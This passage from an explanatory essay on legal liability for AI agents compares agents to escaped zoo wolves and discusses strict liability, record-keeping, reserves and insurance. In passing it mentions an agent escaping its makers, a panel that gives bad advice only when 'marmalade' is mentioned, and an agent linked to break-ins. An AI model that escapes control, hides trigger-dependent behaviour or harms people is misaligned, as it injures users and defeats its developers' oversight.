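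Some American states would also have to change their laws first. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how Idaho passed the first state "nonpersonhood" law in 2022, after a legislator warned of apes with rights and trees that own themselves.

One important difference between agents and wild wolves is that people build agents and switch them on. No one has to pay for a wild wolf's bite, because no one put the wolf in the forest. An agent that has got away from its makers is more like a wolf that has escaped from a private zoo. Under the common law, anyone who keeps a dangerous wild animal generally has to pay for the harm it does, even if they confined it carefully.

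### Paying without being to blame

The rule about the zoo is an example of strict liability. The owner profits from keeping wolves and the neighbours don't, so it seems fair that she bear the cost when one gets out. The abstract of *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* proposes strict liability for the most capable agents. It also proposes requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do and to set money aside, much as banks do against bad loans.

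This would cover the cases where a negligence claim fails. If the panel gave bad advice only when someone mentioned marmalade, the company would still pay Nadia's father. In the prescription case, the law could make X pay without deciding who should have noticed that HOLD had two meanings.

Insurance could cover the largest losses. Participants in the Washington meeting discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which sets up such a scheme for US nuclear power. According to Keith, experts there warned that insurers would struggle to price the risk, partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A shared weakness could cause many losses at once, which an insurer might not survive.

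None of this would show that anyone was to blame. Matthias wrote about both responsibility and liability, but a compensation scheme can close only the part of his gap that concerns money. It could even make the question of responsibility easier to ignore. If OpenAI paid for every break-in automatically, it might never have to explain whether its staff saw the warnings that Bonta says they missed. Criminal courts usually need proof of what somebody knew or intended, which is why some of the experts in Washington warned against treating an agent's crime as its developer's.

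People can also be to blame without owing compensation. An engineer who noticed that the panel ignored the risk of a stroke, but kept quiet because the launch was on Monday, may never be sued. Her employer pays Nadia's father because it sold him the panel. Whether he would be right to resent anyone at the company depends on what she and her colleagues knew before the launch.
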